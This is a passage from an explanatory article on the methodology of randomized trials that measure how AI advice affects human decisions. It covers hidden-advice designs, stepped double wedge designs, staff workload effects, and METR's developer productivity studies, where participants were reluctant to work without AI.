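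The table applies the same assumptions to all three patterns, with constant exposure changing the chance of following advice by 20 points.

| Pattern | Error if half of the advice is hidden | Error if 5% is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance | 6 points too low | 0.6 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | 6 points too high | 0.6 points too high |
| Gradual learning | 10 points too low | 1 point too low |

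Over-reliance improves decisions in this model only because the model assumes that nurses can't tell good advice from bad. If they used to catch most of the AI's mistakes and gradually stopped, over-reliance could make decisions worse, and the trial would overstate the benefit.

Hiding the AI's advice in only a small share of cases nearly removes these errors, because nurses then see almost as much advice as they would under full use. But the models assume that using the AI doesn't change how well nurses decide alone. The less often the hospital hides the advice, the less practice nurses get at deciding alone. If they do lose skill, hiding the advice in 5% of cases leaves nearly all of that loss in the comparison.

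*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* adds that people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees risk scores for only half of defendants may ignore the scores altogether, although the same judge would use a score shown for every defendant. The Dane County researchers found no significant evidence that one case affected the next. But their test varied the order of the cases, not the share that had a score, so it could not detect a habit that depends on that share.

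### Staggering when people start and stop

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a stepped double wedge design, which randomizes people instead of cases. Some always have the AI, some never do, and the others start or stop using it at different times. In a simplified version with four groups, all the figures in the hospital's first table come from month 3.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Right in month 3 |
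|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | Q(1, 1) |
| Never | None | None | None | Q(0, 0) |
| Starts in month 3 | None | None | AI | Q(0, 1) |
| Stops in month 3 | AI | AI | None | Q(1, 0) |

For example, comparing nurses who have just stopped using the AI with those who never started gives the skilling effect. In the full design, one group starts and another stops in every period after the first, so researchers can see how each effect develops. The design assumes that nurses in different groups don't influence one another and that nobody changes how they work because they expect to gain or lose the AI.

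The main drawback is lower precision. With 40 nurses and five periods, Wang and Baiocchi's formula puts about six nurses in the "never" group, five in the "always" group and three to five in each of the other eight. By the last period, only the 11 nurses in the "never" and "always" groups still help measure the global effect. Its margin of error is then nearly twice as wide as it would be if half the nurses always had the AI and half never did.

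Hiding advice case by case can be more accurate overall despite its bias, because it compares each nurse's aided decisions with the same nurse's unaided ones. In simulations where over-reliance grew and half of the advice was hidden, the stepped design had the smaller total error only with more than about 175 decision-makers when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when that influence was a quarter as strong. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. Deskilling would favor the stepped design, but the simulations assume there is none.

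A simpler plan for a hospital with 40 nurses would be to give the AI to a random half of them for six months, then take it away for a few weeks while the other half continued without it. The first stage measures the global effect, the second measures the skilling effect, and both use all 40 nurses.

### Lessons that carry over and scores that staff look up

Using an AI can also improve people's unaided decisions. A nurse may notice that the AI often recommends calling patients who have just started a blood thinner, and begin calling such patients even when the advice is hidden. If a year of learning this way raised unaided accuracy from 80% to 84%, the hospital would measure a benefit of 86% − 84% = 2 points, although the global effect is still 6 points.

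In the hospital's records, nurses' decisions in hidden cases would gradually match the stored advice more often. To find out how much of the change the AI caused, the hospital needs a randomly chosen group of nurses who never use it.

Agreement also rises if nurses look up the hidden advice, ask a colleague who can see it or put the case into another AI. This can happen from the first day, whereas learning takes time. Nurses who look up the advice will also repeat some of the AI's odd mistakes, which nurses who have only learned its general lessons are less likely to make. Access logs can show some of this activity, but not conversations between colleagues.

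The hospital should block access to hidden scores where it can. If nurses find some anyway, it should keep those cases in the analysis, as with overridden draws, because they are probably the hardest ones. If nurses see all of the advice meant to be visible and 20% of the advice meant to be hidden, the draw changes what they see in only 80% of cases. A measured benefit of 4 points then implies a benefit of 4 / 0.8 = 5 points in those cases, using the same division as for the effect of a call and similar assumptions.

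### When one patient's call affects another's

Withholding calls from some patients can give nurses more time for the others. Suppose a ten-minute call lowers the risk of readmission by 3 points and a twenty-minute call lowers it by 5. If the hospital withholds half of its calls, nurses may spend twenty minutes on each of the rest. The trial would then show a benefit of 5 points, but calling everyone would lower the risk by only 3. If the hospital withholds only 5% of calls, nurses gain little extra time and the result is closer to normal practice.

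*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in programs where a limited number of staff respond to people as they need help. One such program, Keheala, supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya. Patients confirm each day that they have taken their medicine, and a supporter contacts those who don't. If a trial enrolls more patients without hiring more supporters, patients wait longer and the program helps each of them less. Beyond a certain size, adding patients can therefore make a trial less likely to detect a benefit.

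Limited time can also affect how nurses respond to the AI. If they can act on only 20 alerts a day, they may follow nearly all the alerts they see when half are hidden, but ignore many when all are visible. The trial would then overstate what the full system achieves.

The hospital should record how long patients wait, how long calls last and how many patients each nurse handles, and report these with the result. Boutilier and colleagues warn that otherwise a trial may make a good program look ineffective when it was only short of staff. The hospital can also randomly vary the share of advice it hides, for example hiding 5% on some wards and 50% on others. If the measured benefit differed between the two sets of wards, that would suggest that workload or habit matters.

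If staff or patients influence one another directly, the hospital may need to randomize whole wards or clinics, which makes the estimate less precise.

### When people refuse to work without the AI

People who come to value a tool may refuse to join a trial that sometimes takes it away. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in two studies of software developers.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by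 20%. Even after using AI, they misjudged how long the work would have taken without it.

Most developers followed the rules. Becker and colleagues found AI use in only 3 of 54 screen recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and at least one of those cases seemed accidental. But one developer said afterwards that they would probably not take part again, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

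This reluctance was much more common in METR's second study, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that some people declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

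Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts 40 of them to 2 hours each and the other 60 to 9.5 hours each, so it reduces the total time by 35%. If developers keep 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, a trial of the remaining 70 finds a reduction of only 16%.

In the second study, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much. Some developers also worked on other things while AI agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

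METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. More people might follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, but each hour of work would cost more. Setting fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would reduce some of the task-selection problems, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might join if they might have to work entirely without AI.

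A hospital has an advantage over METR because its patients arrive whether or not the nurses want to include them. It should enter every eligible patient in the draw automatically and keep patients in the comparison even if their nurses refuse to decide without the AI. It should also record refusals, since a rising number would be an early sign that the comparison is becoming less reliable.

Hiding the advice less often may help too. A developer who won't give up AI on half of their tasks might accept losing it on one in twenty. But with 800 tasks, only 40 would be done without AI, and the margin of error would be more than twice as wide as with an even split.
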